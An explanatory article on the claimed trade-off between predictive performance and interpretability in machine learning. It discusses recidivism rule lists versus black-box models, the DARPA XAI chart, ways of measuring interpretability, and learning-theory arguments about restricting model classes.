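# Whether performance and interpretability must trade off, and how the two are compared

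## What is the claimed trade-off between performance and interpretability?

Machine learning builds predictive models by fitting them to data instead of writing them by hand. People judge these models by their performance, meaning how well they do their task by a stated score, and often also by their interpretability, meaning how far a person can understand how they reach their outputs. Many researchers believe that the models that predict best are the hardest to understand, so insisting on an understandable model means accepting more errors. Others think this is false for most of the problems where understanding matters. The dispute predates the current wave of AI, and its names include the accuracy-interpretability trade-off, the performance-explainability trade-off and the Occam dilemma.

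### One prediction, two kinds of model

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes CORELS, a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules. One list it found uses three rules to predict whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will face a new criminal charge within two years. It predicts a new charge if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or if the defendant has more than three prior offences. Otherwise, it predicts none. A judge can apply these rules in her head, and a defendant can see which rule applied to him.

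The court could instead use a boosted ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many small models, often hundreds, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Nobody can follow that calculation by hand. What would the court lose by choosing the list?

Performance has to be measured on cases held back from the fitting (test performance), because a large enough model can memorise its training cases and so do better on them than it will on new people. Angelino and colleagues split 6,907 records into ten parts, fitted on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been held back once. Lists of this kind got 66.5% of the held-back cases right on average. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use and that draws on more than 130 factors, got 66.0%. Predicting "no new charge" for everyone would get about 54%.

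That last comparison is famous, but it is weaker evidence about the trade-off than it seems. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for a function whose owner keeps it secret. COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. So the tie between 66.5% and 66.0% is evidence that secrecy brought no gain in accuracy in Broward County. The rule lists also matched random forests, which is more relevant to the trade-off because random forests are too complicated to follow.

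Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, compared interpretable models with black boxes, including XGBoost, a boosted ensemble. They used a different outcome, a new conviction, and data from Broward County and Kentucky. They scored the models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender. On two-year predictions, the best interpretable model came within 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the best black box in Broward, and within 0.7 to 0.9 points of XGBoost in Kentucky.

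One of the interpretable models for Broward is a three-line table. It gives a person one point each for being 31 or younger, having four or more prior misdemeanour charges, and having any charge in the last three years. No points means a 12% risk, and three points means a 73% risk. Other interpretable models came closer to XGBoost than tables like this did. In Kentucky, the tables scored below the other interpretable models, one of which used 28 thresholds across 14 features. The term "interpretable" therefore covers both tables short enough to memorise and models that take a page of curves to display.

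### The models and how to compare them

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression is a linear model that turns the sum into a probability. The three-line table is also a linear model, with few features and whole-number weights. A generalised additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight with a curve. Rudin (2025) uses age to explain the difference in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. In a linear model, every extra year shifts the score by the same amount. But the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, and a GAM can represent that shape. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a popular GAM that adds terms for some pairs of features.

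A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, in which each answer leads to another question or to a leaf that holds the prediction. A rule list is a tree in which one answer to each question always leads directly to a prediction. CART, the classic tree-building program from 1984, picks the question that looks best at each step and never revises earlier choices, while CORELS searches for the best rule list overall. An ensemble combines many models. A random forest combines the votes of trees grown on randomly varied data, and boosting builds its trees in sequence. A neural network passes the input through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. Training sets the weights, which may number in the billions.

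Rudin calls a model interpretable when its makers have constrained its form so that a person can use it or check it against domain knowledge. Linear models, GAMs, small trees and rule lists are the standard examples of inherently interpretable models. Post-hoc methods instead explain a black-box model after training. Many of them work on any model, so they don't reduce its accuracy. But their explanations may not be faithful, meaning they may not match what the model computes. Rudin objects that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, so anything shorter must be wrong somewhere.

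Once every model has two scores, comparing them calls for the idea of a Pareto frontier: the set of models that nobody can improve on one axis without making them worse on the other. A trade-off exists along the frontier. A model that lies off it can get better on both counts. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) has a good example. Its method, KernelICL, predicts a new case from a weighted mix of training examples, and a user can turn a dial so that fewer examples carry the weight and a person could look through them. Averaged over 55 datasets, turning the dial past its most accurate setting costs accuracy. Yet at similar sparsity one version of KernelICL beats ordinary nearest-neighbour prediction by about five points, so anyone using the ordinary method could gain accuracy without having more examples to read. (The gain comes from a learned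 measure of similarity, which is itself hard to read and which a count of examples leaves out.)

### Four claims under one name

People who affirm or deny "the trade-off" often have different claims in mind. At least four are in circulation:

- The shrinking claim: within one family of models, making the model smaller costs accuracy.
- The best-known claim: for a given task, the best interpretable model anyone has found is less accurate than the best black box anyone has found.
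- The existence claim: for some tasks, no interpretable model, found or unfound, is as accurate as the best black box.
- The universal claim: the same is true of every task.

The shrinking claim is close to a truism on training data. CORELS, for instance, looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ at 0.01, a further rule gets in only if it removes at least one percentage point of training error, so a higher price buys a shorter list and a somewhat worse fit. On test data this is less certain, because the extra rules may only have fitted noise. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports clear trade-offs within families all the same. Adding polynomial terms to a linear model raised its accuracy and made the number of terms explode. With trees the price was partly of another kind: a program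 that optimises the whole tree gave much sparser trees than the standard method but took up to a hundred times as long. None of this involves a black box, and one can accept all of it while denying the other three claims.

Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, made the best-known claim of a trade-off, which concerned the transparent tools of the day. They found that the tree programs CART and C5.0 could not be tuned to match random forests and other black boxes. But many quite different methods had tied for first place, which suggested to them that there was a large class of about equally good models, some of which might be readable.

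*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) is harder to classify. It describes a model that closes "much of the accuracy gap" with 14 to 28 times fewer components than XGBoost, EBM or a third boosted model. The paper presents this as further evidence for Rudin, but some of the gap remains. Since EBM is itself a GAM that most people would call interpretable, part of the remaining gap seems to support the shrinking claim rather than show that interpretability itself reduces accuracy.

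Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, formulates the existence claim simply: a trade-off exists when no model under consideration both has a loss within some margin ε of the best and satisfies the chosen interpretability constraint. Whether there is a trade-off can therefore depend heavily on ε. Among the models that Wang and colleagues tried on the two-year predictions in Kentucky, with the margin measured in AUC, there is a trade-off at a margin of half a percentage point but not at a full point.

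It also shows why the existence claim is hard to establish. One good interpretable model refutes it for a task, but a failed search for one proves little because the search may have been poor. For small problems, CORELS can certify that no list built from the candidate rules scores better on its training objective than the one it found. That certificate covers only one kind of model on one training set, and no comparable certificate covers everything a person might find readable.

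A single counterexample refutes the universal claim. The universal claim implies the existence claim, and wherever the existence claim is true, so is the best-known claim. The reverse inferences are invalid, though people often argue as if they were valid.

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) give the most careful formal statement of the trade-off in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. In their version, for some real-world tasks, "increasing the performance of the model necessarily decreases the explainability of the model", and the reverse. The words "some" and "necessarily" make this roughly the existence claim, but read literally it is stronger, since it would rule out improving even a clumsy first attempt in both respects. Their revised version fixes this by adding development time. The conflict remains when that time is fixed,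 but with more of it the developers may find a model that is better in both respects. This brings the statement much closer to the best-known claim, because it is now about what a team can find in a limited time.

### Where the belief comes from

The usual reference for the trade-off is Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001). Breiman, a statistician who helped create CART and then developed random forests, criticized colleagues who fitted simple models such as logistic regression, drew conclusions from the coefficients and seldom checked how well the models predicted. He contrasted them with the "algorithmic" culture, which judged a model by its test error. But he wrote that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability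 and an A+ for prediction.

Breiman supported the prediction grades with data, but the interpretability grades were his own judgement. He compared single CART trees with forests on ten datasets, and the forest had a lower error rate on all ten, though by very uneven amounts. In recognising letters, the tree's error was 12.4% and the forest's 3.4%. In predicting diabetes, the figures were 25.3% and 24.2%. He did not see the dilemma as a reason to settle for simple models, because he wanted accurate information about the world and thought one could get it by building an accurate black box and then examining it.

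Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, objected in print at the time. His additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin, reviewing the exchange in 2025, argues that it was the norm, and that Breiman saw a conflict because he took "simple" to mean a linear model or a CART tree. CART's failure to find an accurate tree did not show that none existed. In the terms above, Breiman had evidence for the best-known claim but stated something close to the universal one.

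### Who holds what today

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the most prominent critic and co-wrote all the recidivism studies described above. Her 2018 paper calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off, which denies only that the trade-off always exists. Her positive claim is limited to structured data with meaningful features, where she sees little difference between complex and simple models after proper preprocessing. Her 2025 paper holds that the trade-off does not exist for noisy data, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, as with crime or loan defaults. Part of her reason is that many different models do about equally well on such data. She grants that enormously complex networks dominate image recognition and language, where the input determines the right answer. Breiman's examples of letters and diabetes patients fit that division fairly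 well.

The strongest recent denial of the trade-off comes from Barbiero (2026), who calls it "an artefact of model design" in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. He extends this claim to language models and reports that models built on his theory perform as well as opaque equivalents. He counts a model as interpretable if it satisfies constraints set by the theory itself.

Many other authors take the trade-off for granted. Rudin wrote in 2018 that every recent review she knew of assumed it, and the US defence research agency DARPA illustrated it with a chart that had no data behind it. A recent example is *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), which describes a "fundamental" drawback of interpretable models: lower expressivity, meaning that they can represent a narrower range of functions. Lower expressivity does not necessarily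 reduce accuracy. If the simpler model can represent the true pattern, the other model's extra range does not make it more accurate. The paper partly concedes this when it recommends the most interpretable model that is "just expressive enough".

A third group says that whether there is a trade-off depends on the task. Fazelpour thinks it is a mistake to assume in advance that interpretability will reduce performance. Crook and colleagues accept much of Rudin's case for high-stakes decisions, but they doubt that it carries over to images and language, where decades of hand-built features never performed adequately and networks that learned their own features did. They think the trade-off depends on the features a task requires and the time and expertise available, and that how much weight to give performance and interpretability depends on the stakes. Their claim that the trade-off exists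 for some tasks is compatible with Rudin's claim that it doesn't necessarily exist. On vision and language, they and Rudin differ mainly over how much interpretability anyone could still build in.

*Improving Explanations* (2026), summarizing the literature, calls the existence of the trade-off "contentious". It reports that sceptics tend to say the trade-off is sound in theory but seldom seen in practice, largely because nobody has an objective measure of interpretability. If so, its absence from the data might mean that it is rare, or only that nobody has been able to detect it.

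## What does the interpretability axis measure?

Researchers who draw the trade-off as a curve have put very different measures on the interpretability axis, and the choice of measure can determine whether a trade-off appears.

### The DARPA chart

The best-known chart of the trade-off comes from DARPA's explainable AI programme. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for researchers who might apply for funding, Gunning (2016) plotted more than a dozen kinds of model by prediction accuracy and "explainability". The programme's call for proposals, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), describes the same trade-off as an "inherent tension": the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, are less accurate.

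Rudin, who attributes the chart to the call, describes it as fictional. Besides the missing data, she objects that the axes have no units, so no one can check whether any model is in the right place. The chart looks like the result of running many algorithms on one fixed dataset, but she cannot tell which algorithms would have produced it. She questions whether it is fair to compare CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. She also thinks a fixed dataset is the wrong setting, because data scientists normally examine the first model's results, repair the data and fit again. She adds that anyone can manufacture a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until its accuracy drops.

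The complaint about data is a little unfair to Gunning, who marked the chart "notional". Gunning and Aha used the same word in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* in 2019. Turek, the programme's second manager, also used it in later slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, which date the techniques to "circa 2016". DARPA also wanted to overcome the tension, and asked bidders for models that were more explainable and still performed well. But a notional chart is not evidence for a trade-off, however often people reprint it.

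The chart also ranks types of model, a fault the label doesn't excuse. "Decision trees" get one position on the axis, yet a tree can have three leaves or three thousand. Ranking by type is quick and requires knowing only the model's type, but it ignores everything that varies within a type. It also assumes the trade-off it is supposed to show. If trees count as interpretable and networks don't, whatever their size, then every task on which a network performs best becomes an instance of the trade-off.

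After the programme ended, its managers and evaluator reviewed it in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that the programme had assumed a tension between performance and explainability, which fitted the research results of the time, but that they had since found evidence that explainability can improve performance. They suggested that a system that learns to give explanations along with its answers has more to learn from and so forms better internal representations, though they expected exceptions.

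This is not quite a retraction, because the meaning of "explainability" had changed. On the chart it is a property of a type of model, while in the retrospective it is the ability of a system, often a neural network, to produce explanations that help people. The programme tested this on about 12,700 people. Gunning and Aha had already granted that an automatic measure would be convenient, but they held that explanations must be judged by how much they help users. Their measures include users' ratings of an explanation, how well users can predict what the system will do, and whether users' decisions improve. A deep network with a good explanation interface could score well on all of these and still rank low on the chart's explainability axis.

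### Several properties under one word

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for repeatedly calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He found that the literature used the term for several distinct properties, and his names for them are still used.

The strictest property is simulatability, which a model has if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. The three-rule list for Broward County easily meets this standard. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning of its own, as the question "is diastolic blood pressure over 150?" does in a decision tree. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a single best solution, but nobody can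 guarantee in advance that training a modern deep network will work on a new problem. Lipton treats post-hoc explanation separately because it can tell people something useful about a model that has none of these properties.

A model can have one kind of interpretability and lack another. A linear model with ten thousand features keeps its algorithmic transparency, but no one can simulate it. If its features are elaborate formulas devised to raise accuracy, it loses decomposability as well. A deep network usually works on raw or lightly processed inputs, which at least mean something to a reader. In Lipton's earlier work, linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) only with heavily engineered features. The linear models therefore became more accurate but less decomposable, while keeping their algorithmic transparency. A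 comparison that measured decomposability would find a trade-off among the linear models, but one based only on the type of model would miss it.

He concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since a big enough one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even an easy-to-read weight may mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight correctly describes the model, but a reader who uses it to judge the effect of vaccines could get the sign wrong.

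Lipton asks anyone who makes a claim about interpretability to define it first. By that standard, the claim in the DARPA chart is not definite. The choice of definition depends on why people want to understand the model. He thinks they ask for interpretability when the test score leaves out something they care about, such as fairness or how the model will behave once conditions change. Rudin agrees that no single definition suits all purposes. For structured data she often uses sparsity, reasoning that people can handle only about seven things at once, give or take two. The Kentucky model, with 28 thresholds, is well over that limit.

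### Counting parts and counting steps

The most common measures of interpretability, including sparsity, count the parts of a model. Researchers count the non-zero weights in a linear model, the leaves or all the nodes (the questions plus the leaves) in a tree, and the rules or the conditions inside them in a rule list. These counts are easy to compute, and two people who count the same model will get the same number. But they don't measure whether the parts mean anything to the reader. They are also hard to compare across families of models, because there is no natural way to convert between, say, the difficulty of understanding a leaf and that of understanding a weight. One cautious response is to compare sizes only within a family.

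One can instead count the steps needed for one prediction. Lipton pointed out that a tree's total size may grow much faster than the path from its first question to a leaf, so that "simulatable" could refer to either. The difference can reverse a verdict. Take two models for the same task, with numbers invented for the purpose:

| Model | Accuracy | Total size | Work for one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
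| Linear model with 30 features | 81% | 31 numbers | about 60 operations |
| Decision tree with 200 leaves | 84% | 399 nodes | at most 8 comparisons |

The linear model has 31 numbers (30 weights and a constant), and using it takes 30 multiplications and 30 additions. The tree has 199 yes-or-no questions and 200 leaves, because a tree of this kind always has one fewer question than it has leaves. Eight successive questions can separate up to 256 leaves, so if the tree is well balanced, no case has to pass more than eight.

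With the same models, data and accuracies, whether there is a trade-off depends on how interpretability is measured. Measured by total size, there is a trade-off because the linear model is less than a tenth the size of the tree but three points less accurate, so both are on the Pareto frontier. If we measure work per prediction instead, the tree is better on both counts. It is more accurate and needs less than a seventh of the steps, so the linear model falls off the frontier and there is no reason to use it.

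Both counts are valid. A patient who asks why the tree put her in the high-risk group needs only the eight answers on her own path. A regulator who asks how a model uses age is better off with the linear model, where one weight shows the effect. In the tree, he would have to find every question about age, and the effect of age might differ from branch to branch.

The counts also depend on assumptions about the tree's shape and the difficulty of each step. In a badly lopsided tree with 200 leaves, a case could require 199 questions, which would reverse the second comparison again. The table counts multiplying two decimals as no harder than checking whether a number is above 150, which favors the linear model.

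### Measuring the function, or the reader

All these counts depend on how the model is written down. In 2019, Christoph Molnar and colleagues proposed measuring the function the model has learned instead, which can be done for any model by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. They used three numbers: how many features affect the predictions, how much of the variation in the predictions comes from features acting in combination, and how many straight segments it takes to draw the average effect of each feature. A random forest with thousands of nodes could score well if it had learned something close to a few straight lines.

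The property that makes this measure useful also limits it, because two models that give the same output for every input must get the same score. A forest and a small tree could therefore score the same, even though a person can read off what the tree does but not what the forest does. So the measure is better suited to judging how hard a model would be to summarise afterwards than how hard it is to read.

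Other measures test how well people can follow a model. In a simulatability test, researchers give people a model and some inputs and ask them to work out the outputs. The score is the share they get right, often together with the time they took. Someone given the Broward rules and told that a defendant is 22 with two prior offences should answer "new charge" within seconds. This is closer to what "interpretable" means than any count of nodes, but a person can follow rules correctly without knowing whether they are sensible. The result also depends on who takes the test and how much practice they get.

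It is easier to ask users how clear or useful they find a model or its explanation. DARPA's programme included such ratings, but they measure satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a wrong explanation. Lipton warned that anyone who tunes explanations to please users may unintentionally produce plausible but misleading ones. Ratings and test scores can disagree, and a later section discusses experiments that used them.

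Counting weights is not a useful measure of interpretability for large neural networks, and few people could simulate one. Researchers therefore look at parts of the network, and one measure is how closely a unit matches a human concept. In an image network, they might take many pictures and score the overlap between the places where a unit is active and the places that people have labelled "dog". This score doesn't measure how the network uses the unit. It is also low for a unit that tracks something real that the labellers had no word for.

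Circuit size is the number of units or connections that suffice for the network to do a particular task. A circuit of twenty connections is easier to study than one of twenty thousand, but its parts may still make no sense to anyone, and the circuit covers only the task the researchers chose. In a third approach, one language model writes a description of a unit, another uses the description to predict when the unit will be active, and the score measures how accurate the predictions are. This method is practical for many thousands of units. But because a language model replaces the human reader, a high score shows that a machine could use the description, while a person might not be able to.

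### What a ranking can support

Ranking models from easiest to hardest to understand supports fewer conclusions than counting a decision tree's leaves, because a ranking gives only the order of the models, not the distance between them. A ranking can show whether accuracy tends to rise as models get harder to understand, but not how steeply it rises or whether it levels off.

Ranking models by interpretability doesn't fix the distances between them, so it can't determine the shape of a curve that plots accuracy against interpretability. Suppose that three models, from easiest to hardest to understand, have accuracies of 80%, 84% and 85% (invented figures again). At positions 1, 2 and 3, the curve climbs four points in the first step and one in the second, so the last increase in complexity seems to add very little accuracy. Positions 1, 5 and 5.5 keep the same order, but accuracy now climbs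 by one point per unit at first and two points per unit afterwards, so the curve gets steeper. The shape of the smooth line that people see in the DARPA chart is just as arbitrary.

A buyer often wants to know where the bend is, because it would show her where giving up more understanding stops being worthwhile. A ranking still preserves the Pareto frontier, since whether a model is on it depends only on which of two models does better on each axis. Even a true count of leaves may not measure understanding in equal units. Going from 5 leaves to 15 may reduce a reader's understanding far more than going from 205 to 215.

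To test the trade-off on real data, Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, built a ranking and fitted slopes to it. They used daily counts of cyclists from automatic counters in four cities, with weather, public holidays, lockdowns and new bike lanes as features. They trained the models on half the data and tested them on the other half. For most types of model, they fitted one version with few parameters, one with many, and one with tuned settings.

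They set the interpretability scores in two steps. They took each model type's rank from an earlier survey of explainable AI and checked it against other published rankings, though they acknowledge that these disagreed with each other. Within each type, they then ordered the models by number of parameters. In the combined list, a higher rank means a model is harder to interpret. Because type comes first, the smallest model of a "harder" type always ranks as harder than the largest model of an "easier" one. A linear model with a thousand features would rank as easier to interpret than a network with three units, which is the kind of comparison that Lipton disputed.

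Among the models that Obster and colleagues classed as interpretable, the rank correlation between difficulty and performance was 0.36, where 1 means that harder models always did better and 0 means no relation. Among the black boxes it was −0.05. With only the tuned models, it was 0.38 for interpretable models and 0.2 for black boxes. They conclude that there is a trade-off among interpretable models but not among black boxes.

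The correlations are legitimate because they use only the order of the models, but the slopes are not, because they also depend on how many models are listed. Obster and colleagues report that among interpretable models R², their measure of how closely predictions track the real counts, rises by 0.004 per rank. They also mention that adding a model to the list raises the rank of every model above it by one. Adding a near-copy of each model would therefore put the originals twice as far apart and roughly halve the slope, even though the original models and the cyclists would be the same.

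Their defence of the scale has a more serious problem. They argue that its association with performance "validates" it, because performance is objective. But if the scale has to correlate with performance to count as valid, it can't be used to find out whether interpretability correlates with performance. By the same reasoning, they would have had to reject the scale if the data had shown no trade-off.

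Models with more parameters tended to predict better, which supports the shrinking claim for this dataset. But the interpretable boosting models, which build up a readable sum of effects step by step, often predicted better than the black boxes. That counts against the best-known claim here, although Obster and colleagues present their results in the abstract as reinforcing the idea of a trade-off. They warn against extending any of these findings beyond bicycle traffic in four cities.

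### A score with accuracy inside it

Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, avoided ranks and defined a number for models made of if-then rules. It is a weighted sum:

interpretability = α₁ × predictivity + α₂ × stability + α₃ × simplicity

The analyst chooses the weights, which must add up to 1. Predictivity is the share of a naive predictor's error that the model removes, where a naive predictor is a simple baseline such as always guessing the average. To measure stability, the analyst runs the algorithm on two separate samples and counts the rules the two sets share, after rounding the thresholds so that near-identical rules count as the same. Simplicity is based on the total number of conditions in all the rules. The model with the fewest conditions in the comparison gets 1, and a model with twice as many gets 0.5.

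Stability is a good addition that most other measures leave out. If a slightly different sample of patients would have produced a completely different set of rules, readers should be wary of drawing lessons from the rules they have. The argument for including predictivity is that a model has to be accurate before anyone can have confidence in it. That may be a sensible way to choose a model, but it makes the score unsuitable for studying the trade-off, because plotting the score against accuracy would partly plot accuracy against itself. With equal weights and unchanged stability, a model that gains 0.3 in predictivity and loses 0.2 in simplicity scores as more interpretable, even though its rules are longer.

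A model's score also depends on which other models it is compared with. Suppose, with equal weights and invented figures, that model A has 20 conditions and scores 0.5 on both predictivity and stability, while model B has 40 conditions and scores 0.7 on both. A leads by 0.67 to 0.63. If a third model with only 5 conditions is added, the simplicity of A falls from 1 to 0.25 and that of B from 0.5 to 0.125. B then leads by 0.51 to 0.42, although neither A nor B has changed.

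Margot and Luta acknowledge that their score makes sense only within the set of algorithms compared. They used nine public datasets to illustrate the calculation, not to find the best algorithm. As a remedy, they suggest surveying people about the largest rule set they would be willing to use and measuring simplicity against that size, which would make the score depend partly on readers.

### The performance axis can move too

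Changing the performance score can make a trade-off appear or disappear, just as changing the interpretability measure can. Everyone agrees on how to calculate accuracy, but it is only one of the scores in use.

Suppose a short rule list gets 80% of cases right and always gives its answer a probability of 80%, while a black box gets 81% right and always gives its answer a probability of 99%. The black box is one point more accurate, so by accuracy there is a small trade-off. Log loss takes the probabilities into account. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and lower is better. The rule list scores 0.50 and the black box 0.88, because the black box gave its answer 99% even when the answer was wrong. The rule list is easier to read and also has the better log loss, so by this measure there is no trade-off. A hospital should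 compare the models by log loss if it acts on the probabilities, and by accuracy if it acts only on the yes or no.

The scale matters even for accuracy alone. A rise from 98% to 99% is one point, like a rise from 70% to 71%, but it halves the number of errors. Whether the curve seems to flatten near the top depends on whether one plots points gained or the share of errors removed.

Researchers who compare models on many datasets often report the average rank, where the best model on a dataset gets 1 and the next gets 2. This stops one odd dataset from dominating, but it ignores how large the gaps are. In Breiman's comparison, the forest beat the single tree on every dataset, so its average rank is 1 and the tree's is 2. Those ranks would be the same whether every gap were as wide as the one on the letters dataset or as narrow as the one on diabetes.

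## Does forcing a model to be interpretable have to cost accuracy?

Forcing a model to be interpretable doesn't have to make it less accurate. The requirement rules out some models, possibly including the most accurate one, but it can still lead a learning algorithm to choose a more accurate model than it otherwise would. The algorithm chooses based on a limited sample, and with fewer candidates it is less likely to choose a model that fits that sample but not new data. How much accuracy is lost, if any, therefore depends partly on how much data there is.

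### Interpretability as a restriction on choice

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, answer this question without defining interpretability, since there is no agreed definition. They assume only that each candidate model can be classified as interpretable or not. If H is the set of all candidate models and H_I is the set of interpretable ones, then requiring interpretability means choosing from H_I instead of H.

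Almost any judgement of which models in H are interpretable can define H_I. If H contains decision trees, H_I might be the trees that are at most four questions deep. If H contains neural networks, H_I might be the ones with no hidden layer, which are linear models. H_I could even be the image networks whose most influential regions would look sensible to a panel of people, though nobody could write down a formula for that set. H can also contain two models that give identical outputs but are written differently, with only one counting as interpretable.

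The basic result takes one line. Every model in H_I is also in H, so

lowest true error in H ≤ lowest true error in H_I

where the true error is the chance of a mistake on a new case from the same source. This has nothing to do with interpretability in particular. It would be just as true if H_I contained the models whose file names begin with B. The same reasoning applies to training error, so a learner with more candidates can always fit its training cases at least as well.

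But the learner can't measure the true error, so in the simplest version of the theory it picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the training cases. A hospital might have fifty patient records and a set of candidates so large that it includes a rule for every combination of birthday and postcode. Some of those rules will, by luck, perfectly separate the sick from the healthy among the fifty and fail on the next patient. A small set contains fewer rules like that, so the rule with the fewest training mistakes is more likely to work on new patients.

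### How more data can reverse the result

It helps to split the error of a learned model into three parts. Unavoidable error is what even the best conceivable model would get wrong, because cases with identical inputs sometimes turn out differently. Approximation error is the extra error of the best model in the chosen class. Estimation error is the further error of the model that the learner actually picked from that class. (Dziugaite and colleagues count the unavoidable part as approximation error. This doesn't affect the comparison, because the unavoidable part is the same for every class.)

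A restriction can only raise the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which estimation error falls as one over the square root of the sample size, so that 100 times the data divides it by ten:

| Class and sample | Unavoidable | Approximation | Estimation | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, original sample | 10% | 2% | 1% | 13% |
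| Unconstrained, original sample | 10% | 0% | 4% | 14% |
| Constrained, 100 times the data | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | 12.1% |
| Unconstrained, 100 times the data | 10% | 0% | 0.4% | 10.4% |

With the original sample, the interpretable model is one point more accurate, so there is no trade-off. The two model classes tie at 2.25 times that sample size, and with 100 times the data the interpretable model is 1.7 points less accurate. Two research teams could therefore study the same task with the same two classes and honestly report opposite results because one had more records.

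The square root comes from a standard bound. Suppose that for every model in a class, the training error is within 3 points of the true error, and that the best model has a true error of 12%. Its training error is then at most 15%. The learner picks the model with the lowest training error, so that model's training error is also at most 15%, and its true error is at most 18%. The estimation error is therefore never more than twice the largest gap between training error and true error. With high probability, that gap is at most about

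√(capacity of the class ÷ number of training cases)

up to a constant and a small term for how certain one wants to be. The usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "predict yes above age t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can say yes to the younger of two people and no to the older one. A subset of a class can't have a higher VC dimension than the whole class.

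Dziugaite and colleagues use this to work out when there is a trade-off. If the training cases far outnumber the capacity of the larger class, both classes have little estimation error, so restricting the class barely improves accuracy. There is then a trade-off only if the restriction noticeably raised the approximation error. With a moderate amount of data, the interpretable class may be less accurate, equally accurate or more accurate. If it is more accurate, the restriction has reduced overfitting. They think this explains why some papers report that interpretability lowers accuracy and others that it raises it, without either being wrong.

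However, a larger class can sometimes have the smaller estimation error. When a class contains a model with almost no error, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to capacity ÷ cases, rather than the square root of that ratio. With 10,000 training cases, and leaving out constants, a class with a capacity of 100 has a bound of 10% at the slower, square-root rate, while a class with four times the capacity has a bound of 4% at the faster rate. If only the larger class contains a nearly perfect model, it may therefore have less of both kinds of error. This may be part of why complex networks do so well at recognising images, where the picture usually determines the right answer, and have less of an advantage in predicting crime.

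These bounds are worst cases, and real learners often do much better. Large networks can often fit any labeling of their training cases, so the VC bound guarantees nothing about them, yet they predict well. The theory also requires deciding which models are interpretable without using the training data. A team violates this requirement if it fits fifty trees and then calls "interpretable" whichever one makes sense given its own patients. Dziugaite and colleagues leave this case as an open problem.

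Some demands for understanding don't restrict the choice of model. Fazelpour, who adopts the same picture, points out that the picture doesn't apply to post-hoc methods that work on any model. Other demands restrict the choice indirectly. For example, doctors may want a trustworthy margin of error with each prediction. The theory behind such margins is firmer for linear models than for deep networks, and in practice that may determine which model a hospital uses.

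### The exchange rate and the cost of searching

One way to restrict the choice of model is to limit its size. Another is to penalize size, as CORELS does by adding λ × number of rules to the training error. Rudin recommends the same objective for other logical models, with leaves or conditions in place of rules.

λ works as an exchange rate: it is the extra training error that a user will accept to get rid of one rule. The data don't determine it, so someone has to decide how much a shorter model is worth.

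Penalizing each rule by λ and limiting the number of rules can lead to different models. Suppose the best list with one rule has a training error of 30%, the best with two rules 28%, and the best with three rules 20%. All three are on the Pareto frontier. But the two-rule list beats the one-rule list only if λ is below 0.02, and it beats the three-rule list only if λ is above 0.08, so no value of λ selects it. As λ rises past 0.05, the choice jumps from three rules to one. A user who wanted exactly two rules would have to set a limit.

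Finding the model that minimises this objective is computationally hard. Rudin says that checking every possible model could take a laptop until the end of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS needed less than a minute on the Broward County records, because its designers proved theorems that let it discard enormous numbers of lists without checking them. Older methods such as CART are fast, but they might use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy.

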